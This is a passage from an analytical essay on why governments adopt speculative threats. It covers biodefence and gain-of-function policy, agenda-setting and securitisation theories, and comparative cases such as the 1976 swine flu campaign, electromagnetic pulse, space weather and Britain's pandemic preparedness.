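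If the FBI was right about Ivins, the government spent billions of dollars on a foreign threat after an attack by one of its own defence scientists. Much of this money paid for new high-security laboratories, which gave more people access to dangerous germs. The threat would still be real, because Ivins's guilt would show that one skilled person with the right materials could kill. Leitenberg accepted that the same anthrax could have done much more harm.

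The policy analyst Gerald Epstein gave the best reply to Leitenberg's wider argument. He told Congress in 2005 that defences take years to build and that biological skills and equipment would keep spreading in that time, so what terrorists could do at the time mattered less than what they would "inevitably" be able to do later. Leitenberg replied that "inevitably" might be much longer than the several years Epstein meant. The record so far favours Leitenberg, because no terrorist group has caused mass casualties with a biological attack in the two decades since. But Epstein's argument is about the direction of change, and the research that began to alarm officials in 2001 supports it.

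### Experiments that alarmed officials

In early 2001 Australian scientists reported that, while trying to sterilise mice with an altered mousepox virus, they had accidentally produced one that killed mice, including many that had been vaccinated. Mousepox does not harm people, but it is related to smallpox, and readers wondered whether someone could alter smallpox in the same way. In 2002 researchers in New York announced that they had made poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, so locking up every sample of a virus would no longer be enough to stop people from obtaining it. In 2005 American scientists reconstructed the influenza virus that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919.

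The fiercest dispute began in 2011, after Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people.

These scientists meant no harm, and most were trying to understand or prevent disease. Like the Soviet programme, their work showed what skilled people could do, but they published it, and it kept getting easier to repeat. It also introduced a danger that did not depend on bad intentions, since a virus might escape from a laboratory by accident.

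Supporters said the flu experiments showed which changes in wild viruses to watch for and helped in choosing vaccines. Opponents thought safer research could provide most of these benefits. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, two American public health researchers, estimated in 2014 that each year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier calculated that his own laboratory would cause one less than once in 33 billion years, a rate more than 3 million times lower.

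The estimates differ so much mainly because Lipsitch and Inglesby started from recorded accidents in high-security laboratories, while Fouchier multiplied together the small chances that each of his safeguards would fail. Multiplying is correct only if the safeguards fail independently. One careless manager or badly maintained building could weaken several at once, so Fouchier's figure is almost certainly too low. But records from many kinds of laboratory may overstate the risk at one of the best.

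### Rules for dangerous research

The earlier experiments led to the first review system. In 2003 a National Research Council committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink listed seven kinds of experiment, such as making a vaccine useless or a germ more contagious, that deserved review before anyone carried them out or published them. In 2004 the government followed the committee's recommendation and set up a board of scientists and security experts, which could only give advice.

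In December 2011 the board asked the two flu teams to leave out details that might help someone repeat their work. Critics called this censorship, and others pointed out that health officials in countries with bird flu needed the information. The following March, after seeing revised papers, the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. That month the government also ordered its agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous agents.

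After several accidents at federal laboratories in 2014, the Obama administration paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious. The Trump administration lifted the pause in December 2017 and had a health department panel review the riskiest proposals instead. The panel saw only a handful of projects because funding officials decided which proposals qualified for review. The rules applied mainly to government-funded research, so a private company could do much of the same work without review.

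Covid-19 made this a national political issue because some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan, China. American intelligence agencies agreed that nobody had developed it as a weapon, and most thought that nobody had genetically engineered it, but they disagreed about whether it had spread naturally from animals or escaped in a research accident. The pandemic therefore did not show that terrorists could build such a disease, though it would be powerful evidence for regulating research if the virus did escape from a laboratory.

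In May 2024 the Biden administration published stricter rules, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an order to replace them. The order covered "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make a pathogen more harmful. It ended federal funding for such research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. It also suspended such research in the United States until the White House science office wrote a new policy, which was due within 120 days. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years.

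By July 2025 the NIH had identified more than 40 projects that might fall under the order and told researchers to suspend work on them. Some involved tuberculosis, and scientists objected that this was routine research on a disease that kills more than a million people a year. The science office missed its September deadline for the replacement rules. The broad pause reduced the risk of an accident, but laboratories still had no guidance on which experiments they could safely resume.

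### White House offices that come and go

Responsibility for the threat within the White House has been just as unsettled. Clinton created a health security post on the National Security Council staff in 1998. The Bush administration dropped it in 2001 and brought it back after the anthrax letters. In 2016, after an Ebola epidemic in West Africa had caught governments unprepared, the Obama administration set up a directorate for global health security and biodefence.

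In May 2018 John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, merged this directorate into a larger one that also dealt with weapons of mass destruction. Its head, Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer, left and nobody replaced him. When Covid-19 arrived, Beth Cameron, who had led the original directorate, argued that the merger had slowed the American response by removing the one official whose only job was to press for early action. Tim Morrison, who had run the merged directorate, replied that most of the experts had stayed and worked better alongside colleagues who handled related threats.

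The pandemic could not settle this argument. A separate directorate might have made little difference, since countries with very different arrangements did badly and the president ignored some warnings that reached him. The pandemic also showed that the United States was unready for a fast-spreading disease after two decades of spending on biodefence, and that planners had prepared mainly for influenza.

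Lederberg's promise that the money would help against natural disease nevertheless proved partly true. The Pentagon had supported early work on the kind of vaccine that Moderna later made against Covid-19. A federal agency that Congress created in 2006 to develop medicines against biological attacks and pandemics also helped pay for several Covid-19 vaccines. Companies had the first ready within a year.

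President Biden restored the separate directorate in 2021. In December 2022 Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy by law, so that a later president could not simply merge it into another office. It opened in 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a doctor and retired Air Force general.

The law made it harder for a president to abolish the office but did not guarantee that anyone would work there. Friedrichs and most of the staff left when Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. Gerald Parker, an experienced biodefence official, took charge of biosecurity at the National Security Council but resigned in July 2025.

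## Why governments adopted these threats when they did

Governments took up the three threats at very different speeds. Responsibility for biological terrorism was officially assigned three months after the Tokyo subway attack, while NASA opened an office for asteroid impacts 36 years after its advisers raised the threat. Political scientists have four main explanations for when governments take up an issue. They based these on cases such as health policy, oil spills and the Cuban missile crisis, so threats that have never happened at the feared scale are a hard test of the explanations.

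### Four explanations

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, spent the late 1970s interviewing people in Washington about health and transport policy. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he argued that problems, solutions and politics develop largely independently of one another. Officials notice problems through statistics, complaints about existing programmes or sudden events. Specialists work on solutions, often for years before anyone has a use for them. Politics changes with elections, the public mood and new appointments. Sometimes a policy window opens, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in a restatement of the theory, describe as an often brief chance to join the three and get an issue onto the agenda. Kingdon called the people who join them policy entrepreneurs, and they are usually advocates who already had a proposal.

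If Kingdon is right, a proposal should predate the event that gets it adopted, and an advocate who misses one window should have to wait for another. But his theory is mainly about attention. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, asks why governments never adopt some of the policies that reach the agenda. The 2005 law that ordered an asteroid survey without funding it shows how wide the gap between attention and adoption can be.

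In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied one part of Kingdon's theory, the sudden event, by comparing earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear power plant accidents. He calls an event "focusing" if it is sudden and rare, does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. Such events help people who want change, but Birkland found that those people must be organised enough to use them. A community of scientists and engineers pressed for better earthquake policy, while no comparable group did so for hurricanes. On this account, attention should rise sharply straight after an event, and most where advocates are well organised. A later encyclopedia article, *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, adds that these events work differently at different times and in different policy areas, which is surely true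 but makes the theory harder to refute.

In *Security* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argue that an issue becomes a security matter when someone presents it as a threat to the survival of something valued, such as a state, and an audience accepts this. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* compares this to betting or making a promise, where saying the words performs the act. If the audience is not persuaded, the speaker has only made an attempt. Hansen and Nissenbaum's *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009) describes the scale that the three theorists used. It runs from issues that the state ignores, through ordinary political issues that compete for money, to securitised issues, which officials handle faster and sometimes outside the normal rules. In this theory, the danger itself need not change for a government to adopt a threat.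 Adoption should follow a change in who is speaking and who believes them, and it should bring exceptional measures.

Graham Allison and Morton Halperin studied rivalries inside governments. Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971) included an account of policy as the result of bargaining among officials whose views depend heavily on their jobs. Halperin applied similar ideas to foreign policy more widely in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy*. According to the summary by its publisher, Brookings, a decision that looks coordinated may be a shaky compromise between rival parts of the government.

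Auburn University's *Bureaucratic politics* gives a crude version of this explanation, in which every bureau constantly tries to enlarge its budget, staff and freedom to act, often by lobbying for wider responsibilities. Halperin offered a subtler version. He thought that organisations mainly protect what their members see as their essential work, and may turn away a task that distracts from it. NASA's response to a plan for a $60 million asteroid survey in 1995 is evidence against the crude version, because the agency advised against starting the survey, when a bureau that simply wanted to grow would have asked for the money.

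### The dates compared

The table below applies the same definitions to all three threats. A serious warning comes from recognised experts and reaches people who could act on it. The triggering event is the earliest event, real or staged, that officials responded to with a study or an order. An office counts if it must respond to the threat or organise the response, so bodies that only set standards are excluded. A budget is large if it is about ten times what the same programme received a few years earlier.

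| | Computer attack | Asteroid impact | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First serious warning | 1967, Ware's paper | 1980, NASA's outside advisers | 1990, Lederberg's question to the White House |
| First official study | 1967–70, Pentagon task force | 1981, Snowmass workshop | 1992, congressional report on technology and terrorism |
| Triggering event | June 1997, Eligible Receiver | 1989, Asclepius passes the Earth | March 1995, Tokyo subway attack |
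| First named office | December 1998, joint task force | January 2016, Planetary Defense Coordination Office | June 1995, Public Health Service |
| First large budget | 2010, Cyber Command | 2013, request for $40.5 million | late 1998, $173.1 million for the health department |
| Warning to office | 31 years | 36 years | 5 years |
| Event to office | 18 months | 27 years | 3 months |
| Warning to large budget | 43 years | 33 years | 8 years |

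Some of these entries are weaker than others. The entry for computer defence uses the year Cyber Command opened because no continuous budget is available. Wright traces the idea of turning the new biology into a tool of defence back to the 1992 report, but the government did not formally assess the risk of a biological attack until 2006.

The order of these steps varied. Asteroid searches received their first large budget three years before they had an office, while the Pentagon had an office for computer defense twelve years before it created Cyber Command. A government can evidently fund preparations before any office is responsible for them, and the office it makes responsible may receive little money.

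The length of the delay also depends heavily on the starting point. The next table gives the number of years from each of four starting points to the first named office.

| Starting point | Computer attack | Asteroid impact | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest warning in the histories | 31 (1967) | 75 (1941) | 26 (1969) |
| First serious warning | 31 (1967) | 36 (1980) | 5 (1990) |
| Triggering event | 1.5 (1997) | 27 (1989) | 0.25 (1995) |
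| Last striking event before the office opened | 0.8 (Solar Sunrise) | 2.9 (Chelyabinsk) | 0.25 (Tokyo) |

The 1969 entry records a scientist's fear, which Wright quotes, that biological weapons would not remain "in the category of useless weapons" forever. Asteroid impact has the longest delay and biological attack the shortest whichever starting point one uses, so that ranking is fairly secure. The lengths of the delays are less secure, since the wait for an asteroid office falls from 75 years to less than three if it is measured from the last striking event. A starting point of this kind will nearly always produce a short delay, because the historian has picked the event for being close in time to the office's creation.

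The measured delay also depends on the end point chosen. Computer attack took 17 years if the NSA's limited role under the 1984 directive counts as ownership, and asteroid impact took 18 if NASA's 1998 search programme counts.

Whether the response to biological attack looks fast also depends on what the column measures. Officials addressed terrorism with known germs before they worried much about altered ones. In 1974 Fred Iklé, who directed the American arms control agency, told Congress that advances in biology could be "abused for weapons purposes". The government set up its first board to advise on such research in 2004. The wait between his warning and the board was 30 years, almost as long as for computer attack.

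These figures are useful for comparing threats under one rule, but not for estimating how long a government usually takes to accept a new threat, because a reader could in good faith get almost any answer from them.

### Are triggering events necessary, and are they enough?

Few of the events in these histories meet Birkland's definition. Eligible Receiver was secret and did no lasting harm. Asclepius missed Earth, the comet of 1994 hit Jupiter, and the Tokyo attackers killed people with a chemical. Chelyabinsk and the anthrax letters fit much better. A poor fit is almost unavoidable with a speculative threat, because the threat is no longer speculative once an event occurs at the full scale feared. Advocates therefore have to persuade officials that a near miss, a rehearsal or a related disaster counts as evidence.

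Governments do not need a triggering event to study a threat. The Pentagon set up Ware's task force without a known break-in, and NASA held its 1981 workshop eight years before the asteroid Asclepius passed Earth. Funding can also increase without such an event. The clearest example is the asteroid budget request of 2010, which rose more than fivefold though no event had prompted it.

The claim fits the offices better, because all three opened within three years of a striking event. But such events are common. Asteroid history has five between 1989 and the opening of NASA's office: Asclepius, the comet, the false alarm of 1998, the scare over Apophis in 2004 and Chelyabinsk. The three-year periods after them cover 15 of those 27 years, so an office that opened on a random day in that span would have had a 56 percent chance of opening within three years of the last event. The timing alone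 is weak evidence that Chelyabinsk led NASA to open its office.

Computer attack best supports the view that officials need an event before they adopt a threat, since written warnings had failed to persuade them for years. Even in this case, the NSA staged a mock attack rather than wait for a real one.

Events alone are not enough either, and the comet is the strongest evidence. Congress asked for a survey plan at once, but political support was gone by the time the plan arrived, and NASA did not begin its survey until 1998. This closely matches what Kingdon would expect when advocates miss a window.

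The United States and Japan responded differently to the Tokyo attack. Wright reports that Japan treated it as a crime. It improved video surveillance and police and fire services, and did not even outlaw the cult. The United States, where nobody had died, began building a national programme against biological terrorism. Both governments had the same event to learn from, so the event cannot explain the difference. But Washington had Lederberg, Young, Danzig and Clarke, who had been making the case for years or were ready to take it up.

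An earlier attack, the 1984 salmonella poisonings in Oregon, had much less effect in Washington. Wright finds that few people there connected terrorists with biological weapons when the Cold War ended. The Oregon attack was the better precedent in one respect, because the bacteria made people sick. But nobody died, and no group in the government was ready to make use of the attack.

Politics also helped, and conventional bombings probably made it easier to get money for defence against biological attacks. In the summer of 1996, one bomb killed 19 American servicemen in Saudi Arabia and another killed a person at the Atlanta Olympics. Clinton responded with a spending bill that included $1.1 billion against terrorism, and Republicans who had been calling him a spendthrift gave way with an election near. That year Congress approved $42.6 million for preparing against nuclear, chemical and biological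 attacks, about 0.6 percent of the $6.7 billion that went to counterterrorism.

### Advocates inside and outside government

Only people inside government could take some of the important steps. Minihan could offer NSA staff to attack the Pentagon's networks, Clarke could write a clause into a presidential directive, and Dawson could turn engineers' proposals into instructions to NASA. These cases might suggest that an advocate inside government is more useful than one outside.

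Lederberg is an exception because he held no government office, yet he influenced the budget more than the officials he worked with did. After the 1998 meeting with Clinton, for instance, he persuaded Young to make a much larger spending request. Insiders failed when they worked alone. Young's 1993 exercise changed nothing, and Johnson worked at NASA for seven years before the asteroid budget rose.

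The line between inside and outside is also blurred. Ware worked for a think tank that the Air Force paid for, and he chaired the Pentagon's own task force. Lederberg was in even more places. From Wright's history one can follow him through about sixteen months:

- In August 1997 he brought out a special issue of the *Journal of the American Medical Association* on biological weapons.
- In October a Pentagon panel that included him proposed another $1 billion for chemical and biological defence.
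- In January 1998 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, recommended preparing hospitals for an attack. Young's old office had requested the report, and Lederberg was a member.
- In April he helped choose the experts who met Clinton, and gave the president a copy of the special issue.
- In December the Institute's committee published its final report, which called for large new research programmes.

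These sources were much less independent than they looked, and an official who came across all of them could easily have thought that separate groups of experts had reached the same conclusion. Many other people did take part, some with great authority of their own.

The kind of advocate a proposal needed depended on who controlled the decision. The Pentagon owned the vulnerable computers and could set up a task force by itself, so by 1997 insiders were enough. A national medical stockpile or an asteroid survey needed money from Congress, and outsiders with scientific reputations helped make such an odd request respectable. This fits well with Kingdon's account, in which where advocates worked mattered less than whether they could connect a proposal to people with power.

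### Does money follow existing missions?

Asteroid searches got more money once they could help NASA find somewhere to send astronauts. Until then, NASA had treated the searches as a distraction from science, so the change is good evidence for Halperin's argument.

Biological defence is a less straightforward example. The health department had only an estimated $7 million for counterterrorism in fiscal 1996, and Clarke did not think the department took the danger seriously. Lederberg linked the new task to the department's existing work by arguing that the same spending would help against natural disease. In June 1998 Clinton asked Congress for about $300 million more for defence against biological and chemical terrorism. The request included $51 million for a stockpile of medicines and $43 million to improve disease detection and communication at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.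 The American Society for Microbiology, with some 42,000 members, supported the effort and told senators that the research would be useful even if no attack came.

Advocates partly create the fit between a threat and a mission. This weakens the claim as a prediction, because once a threat has been funded, one can almost always find a mission it fits.

Protecting government communications was already the NSA's job, and the agency was eager for the authority over computers that it received in 1984. But Congress took much of that authority back, and the Pentagon still had nobody in charge of defending its networks in 1998.

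Bureaucratic interest explains who adopts a threat better than it explains when. If agencies always want money and authority, something else must have changed for them to act in 1998 and not in 1988. Nuclear weapons scientists became interested in asteroids as the Cold War ended and their old work looked less secure, and NASA became interested when it needed a destination for its astronauts. Agencies also had a reason to join counterterrorism work once money was available for it. By 1997, more than forty were involved, according to a congressional audit that Wright cites.

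### Exceptional measures

Securitisation theorists expect officials to break normal rules once an audience accepts that survival is at stake. In two of these histories, the audience mostly refused. Congress would not let the NSA supervise civilian computers, and the astronomers at Los Alamos and Erice would not support testing nuclear explosives on asteroids. Both threats later became planning categories anyway, through fairly ordinary task forces, surveys and budget requests.

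Biological terrorism fits the theory better. The experts who met Clinton in 1998 also recommended research on genetically modified germs that nobody was known to have made into weapons. They acknowledged that federal safety rules did not allow the work and that it might alarm other countries. Wright says the public did not learn of this advice until 2001. In August 1998, after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in Africa, the United States fired missiles at a factory in Sudan that it suspected of making chemical weapons. Wright thinks the factory probably made medicines, though some former officials still defend the strike. The government had come to fear terrorists with such weapons enough to attack the factory on disputed evidence.

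Securitisation theory's early judgement on computer attack soon looked wrong. In 1998 Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde cited it as a failed attempt at securitisation because hacking had "no cascading effects on other security issues". The Pentagon approved its task force that December. In 2009 Hansen and Nissenbaum argued that the attempt had since succeeded. Their evidence included a 1996 presidential commission on infrastructure, a 2003 national strategy and a NATO-backed centre that opened in Estonia in 2008, a year after large attacks on Estonian government and business websites.

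They were right that the dismissal had aged badly. But governments also create commissions, strategies and research centres for problems that nobody considers a matter of survival. Under the theory, these are signs of an ordinary political issue unless they come with exceptional powers. The 1996 commission was also two years old when the book appeared, so the book presumably did not treat a commission as enough to move an issue beyond ordinary politics.

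Hansen and Nissenbaum's most useful addition is technification, which means treating an issue as a technical matter for experts and therefore as politically neutral. They were writing about computers, but the idea fits asteroids even better, because asteroids have no motives and no political group takes their side. For most of the history of asteroid searches, astronomers decided which asteroids to look for, and the political debate was over funding.

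### What each kind of evidence can establish

Advocates used very different evidence to persuade officials, and some of it was much better at persuading than at proving.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves unknown | What officials did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged attack: Eligible Receiver | these attackers can enter these systems | whether enemies want to, and how often they will try | set up a task force within 18 months |
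| Calculated frequency: craters and telescopes | how often impacts of each size happen on average | when the next will come, and how many people it would kill | set search targets but provided little money for years |
| Defector's testimony: Alibek | what a weapons programme had made before he left, if he is truthful | whether a smaller group could do the same | debriefed him secretly for six years |
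| Tabletop exercise: Clarke's fictional virus | who lacks plans, powers or supplies | whether the attack is possible | backed more spending |
| Novel or film: *The Cobra Event*, *WarGames* | nothing by itself, though experts can check the plot | how likely the plot is | two presidents questioned their advisers |
| Real incident: Solar Sunrise, Tokyo | such an attack can happen on that scale | whether a larger one will follow | named someone responsible within a year |

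A real incident is the strongest evidence that something can happen, but people easily treat it as evidence of something else. In an analysis for the Washington Institute, a think tank, Clarke acknowledged that the Japanese cult's biological weapons had failed, yet he counted its nerve gas as proof that terrorists "have already begun using weapons of mass destruction". That was true of chemical weapons, but Clarke used one name for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which made success with one look like evidence about the others.

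Defectors had first-hand knowledge that no exercise could supply, and officials used it selectively. From 1992, Alibek told the CIA what he knew. He became a public figure in February 1998, when he told ABC television that Soviet weapons could have killed everyone on Earth several times over. Clarke's exercise for the cabinet followed in March, but by then the government had known Alibek's story for years. The publicity probably mattered more to Congress and the public than to officials.

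Another defector, Hussein Kamel, was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes. After fleeing to Jordan in August 1995, he told American, British and United Nations questioners that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons after the 1991 war. The public did not learn this until February 2003. Officials had good reason to be cautious, since Iraq had lied repeatedly and Kamel might have been lying too, but he was right as far as later inspections could establish. Meanwhile, Iraq's admission that it had once had a biological programme became a standard argument that hostile states might arm terrorists.

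Some demonstrations contained hardly any evidence. In November 1997 William Cohen, the defence secretary, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said the same amount of anthrax spread over Washington would kill half the city's population. Wright says this was a wild overestimate even in conditions that favoured the attacker. Cohen was preparing the public for the vaccination of American troops against Iraqi anthrax, but viewers also learned to fear an attack at home.

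Outsiders can sometimes check the assumptions behind an exercise. *Beyond Cyber-Doom* uses research on past disasters to argue that stories in which broken infrastructure leads to social collapse are unrealistic. A staged attack can test whether hackers could cut off the electricity, but past blackouts are a better guide to how people would behave afterwards.

Preston published *The Cobra Event* in late 1997, more than two years after Clinton's first directive and a year after Congress approved the first preparedness money, so the novel cannot explain why the government first took up the threat. It may have contributed to the much larger sums of 1998. Clinton said that worrying about a biological attack "keeps me awake at night," and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Bad Medicine for Biological Terror* (2000) links his administration's growing fear to the two years after the novel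 reached his reading list.

Officials acted fastest on evidence that they were unprepared. Eligible Receiver and Solar Sunrise showed that nobody at the Pentagon was in charge of the response, and Clarke's exercise showed the same problem in the cabinet. When Senator Nunn ordered a study after the Tokyo attack, he asked his staff how well the government could handle such an attack, not how likely one was. Nobody could have given him a reliable probability, but officials can check whether a stockpile exists, order one if it does not, and expect blame if they fail to.

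Scientists could calculate the odds of a catastrophic asteroid impact, and funding came slowly. Ridicule and NASA's other priorities were partly responsible, but the calculation also gave officials a reason to spend little, because it made a catastrophe in the next century look very unlikely. Officials who worried about biological threats and cyberattacks had no comparable figure to reassure them.

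## Threats that were overstated, neglected or misdescribed

Computer attack, asteroid impact and biological attack all got offices and budgets, so selection bias makes them a poor guide to why governments adopt some threats and not others. All three had determined advocates, but many threats that officials never took up may have had them too. If 30 threats had such advocates and only three got an office, a historian who studied just those three would find an advocate every time and might conclude that advocacy works, although it failed in 27 of the 30 cases.

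Studying only successes also hides how a planning category can go wrong. A government can rush to prepare for something that never comes, leave a threat half-adopted for decades, or rehearse for the wrong disaster. The four cases below include all three mistakes, and a threat that officials accepted with little fuss. They reduce the bias toward successes but cannot remove it, because advocates who failed completely left few hearings or reports to study.

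### The 1976 swine flu campaign

Before 1976, American health officials mostly planned for a pandemic only after someone had found a new virus, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*. That February, a new virus resembling the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic appeared among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. One recruit died, 13 fell ill, and up to 500 seemed to have caught the virus and fought it off. Investigators found no spread outside the camp.

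Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) give the fullest account in *The Swine Flu Affair*, which they wrote for the health secretary who inherited the programme. On 10 March David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), met his outside advisers. Most privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent, but they did not discuss these figures at the meeting. They agreed that people under 50 had no immunity and that, for once, there was time to make a vaccine before the next flu season. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked at what point officials should stop preparing to vaccinate everybody and store the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him.

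Three days later Sencer finished a memo proposing to vaccinate 213 million people in three months for $134 million. He gave his superiors two weeks to decide, because manufacturers had to order the eggs in which they grew the vaccine. Only production had to be approved by then, but Sencer presented production and vaccination as a single decision. President Ford announced the programme before the end of March, less than two months after the CDC identified the virus, and Congress provided $135 million.

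Vaccinations began late, on 1 October, because the vaccine needed further trials in children and the manufacturers would not release it until the government accepted liability for side effects. The CDC was watching for side effects more closely than before, and it found cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse and occasionally kill. Officials suspended the campaign on 16 December. They had vaccinated more than 40 million people, and swine flu had not reappeared. *Vaccine Hesitancy* estimates that there was about one extra case of the syndrome per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 450 in all, though later studies disagree about whether flu vaccines cause it. In February 1977 the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, dismissed Sencer.

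Sencer and his colleague Millar, who had helped run the campaign, later defended it in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They argued that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake. They also said that the CDC had played down the comparison with 1918 and that someone on the health secretary's staff had raised it. The documents do not support this account, since Sencer's own memo listed the link to 1918 among its opening facts, along with the 450,000 Americans who died.

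If the chance of a pandemic was 20 percent or less, the most likely outcome was always that none would come, so it is unfair to blame the advisers because none did. A better criticism is that Sencer could have ordered the vaccine in March and waited for a second outbreak before using it. His staff had rejected this because the vaccine takes two weeks to work, and flu could spread through a city in that time. Edwin Kilbourne, the virologist who most expected a pandemic, still defended immediate vaccination decades later in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. Leading sceptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned the campaign and vaccinated people within two months of swine flu's return, though nobody can now test whether that would have been fast enough.

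### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of radiation that can damage electronics hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. In 1962 an American test over the Pacific knocked out 36 strings of street lights and set off burglar alarms in Hawaii, about 900 miles away. Congress set up a commission on the threat in 2001 under the physicist William Graham. According to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2016), the commission published more than 90 recommendations in 2008.

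In July 2008 Graham told a U.S. House hearing that the commission had tried for over a year, without success, to add an EMP attack to the government's fifteen disaster scenarios. At the same hearing Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described an unpublished novel, *One Second After*, in which such an attack kills 90 percent of Americans within a year, and asked whether this was realistic. Graham replied, "We think that is in the correct range." He reasoned that without modern infrastructure the country could support perhaps 30 million people as a rural economy, about a tenth of its population. His estimate assumes that almost nobody repairs the infrastructure or brings in food from abroad before the other 270 million die.

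The death toll then gained more official standing than its origins justified. Woolsey (2015), a former CIA director, told a Senate committee that the commission had warned of deaths on this scale. Advocates were in effect repeating a figure that Graham had endorsed when someone described a novel to him.

The Pentagon stopped funding the EMP commission on 30 September 2017. Two weeks later, Graham and Pry (2017), in *North Korea Nuclear EMP Attack*, told Congress that the country faced a "potentially imminent and existential threat". They complained that academics had laughed at the idea on national radio, but they also gave their critics some good technical replies. Hawaii was at the far edge of the pulse from the 1962 nuclear test, and equipment then relied on vacuum tubes, which withstand a pulse much better than modern electronics. The mild damage in Hawaii is therefore weak evidence that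 a modern grid would be safe, but this does not show that the grid would stay down for a year.

In April 2019 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, published a three-year study based on laboratory tests and computer models. It found that an electromagnetic pulse could black out several states or more, but would not cause a nationwide collapse in any scenario it examined. Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report* reported that recovery would take about as long as after other large blackouts if companies had protected their equipment against the first, fastest part of the pulse. More than 60 American utilities supported the research, and they had a reason to prefer a reassuring answer because they might have to pay for protection. The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric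 Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) warned that the grid would remain in danger if officials relied on EPRI's methods.

CISA, the federal agency for infrastructure security, takes a middle position. According to its *Electromagnetic Pulse and Geomagnetic Disturbance*, an attacker with basic nuclear weapons might disrupt a region but would be unlikely to cause catastrophic damage across the continent, while a country with an advanced arsenal might do much wider harm during an escalating war. This is probably the most reasonable reading of the evidence, though EPRI was unsure how damaged control equipment would behave in a real attack.

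Official planning has only partly adopted the threat of electromagnetic pulse (EMP). In March 2019, *Executive Order 13865* (Trump, 2019) assigned duties to six cabinet departments and the director of national intelligence. It required a risk assessment every four years and the inclusion of EMP in planners' exercises, but made all of this subject to funding from Congress. The Department of Homeland Security was supposed to coordinate the response, but eighteen months later it was still considering whether it needed an office for the job, according to WaterISAC's *DHS’s Preparations for EMP Threat Include Possible Program Office and Upcoming Exercise* (2020).

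Electromagnetic pulse (EMP) had persistent advocates, supporters in Congress and an official commission, so these are not enough to get a threat its own office. No event had triggered action, no agency wanted responsibility for it, and private companies ran most of the equipment at risk. A single case cannot show which of these three obstacles mattered most.

### Severe space weather

Eruptions on the Sun can disturb the Earth's magnetic field and drive electric currents through power lines. These currents may damage transformers. The last, slowest part of an EMP has much the same effect, but space weather seems to have drawn far less ridicule than EMP.

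The threat from solar storms had historical precedents. In 1989 a storm cut off power in much of Québec for nearly nine hours, and a stronger one in 1859 predated electricity grids. When the National Research Council held its *Severe Space Weather Events* workshop in Washington in May 2008, its organisers could describe a space weather disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina as rare but not inconceivable. A 2013 government report quoted by Universe Today put the possible cost of a once-in-a-century storm to the American power grid at $1–2 trillion, with repairs taking up to a decade. In October 2015 the White House published a national space weather strategy and an action plan.

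Planning for extreme space weather also extended work that people were already doing. Smaller storms had ruined several telecommunications satellites in the 1990s, each of which cost about $200 million to replace, so satellite operators had a use for warnings in ordinary years. Planners did not have to imagine an enemy, or to take advice from people who wanted to build weapons as the astronomers had at Los Alamos.

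Scientists still don't understand the worst case well. CISA notes that extreme storms are too rare to provide much data for prediction. The trillion-dollar estimate, like the estimates of EMP damage, depends on assumptions about how a modern grid would fail. But officials may find a speculative threat easier to discuss when a milder version has already happened.

The dates also suggest that ridicule explains less of the delay over asteroids than the astronomers thought. Hardly anyone laughed at space weather, yet Washington took 26 years after the Québec blackout to publish a strategy for it, almost as long as the 27 years between Asclepius and NASA's asteroid office. The comparison is rough, since publishing a strategy is different from setting up an office.

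### Britain's plan for the wrong pandemic

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), concluded that Britain was badly prepared for a pandemic. Officials had listed, assessed and rehearsed the risk, and in 2019 many people in Britain and abroad thought the country was among the best prepared in the world. Hallett, who chairs the inquiry, found that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

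The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. Hallett found that officials virtually abandoned it when they first tried to use it against Covid-19. Its drafters had thought too little about how to prevent a disease from spreading, whether the response would be proportionate, and how it would affect the economy and society. The country had no system that officials could quickly expand to test people, trace their contacts and isolate the infected. Officials had also failed to learn enough from earlier exercises and outbreaks.

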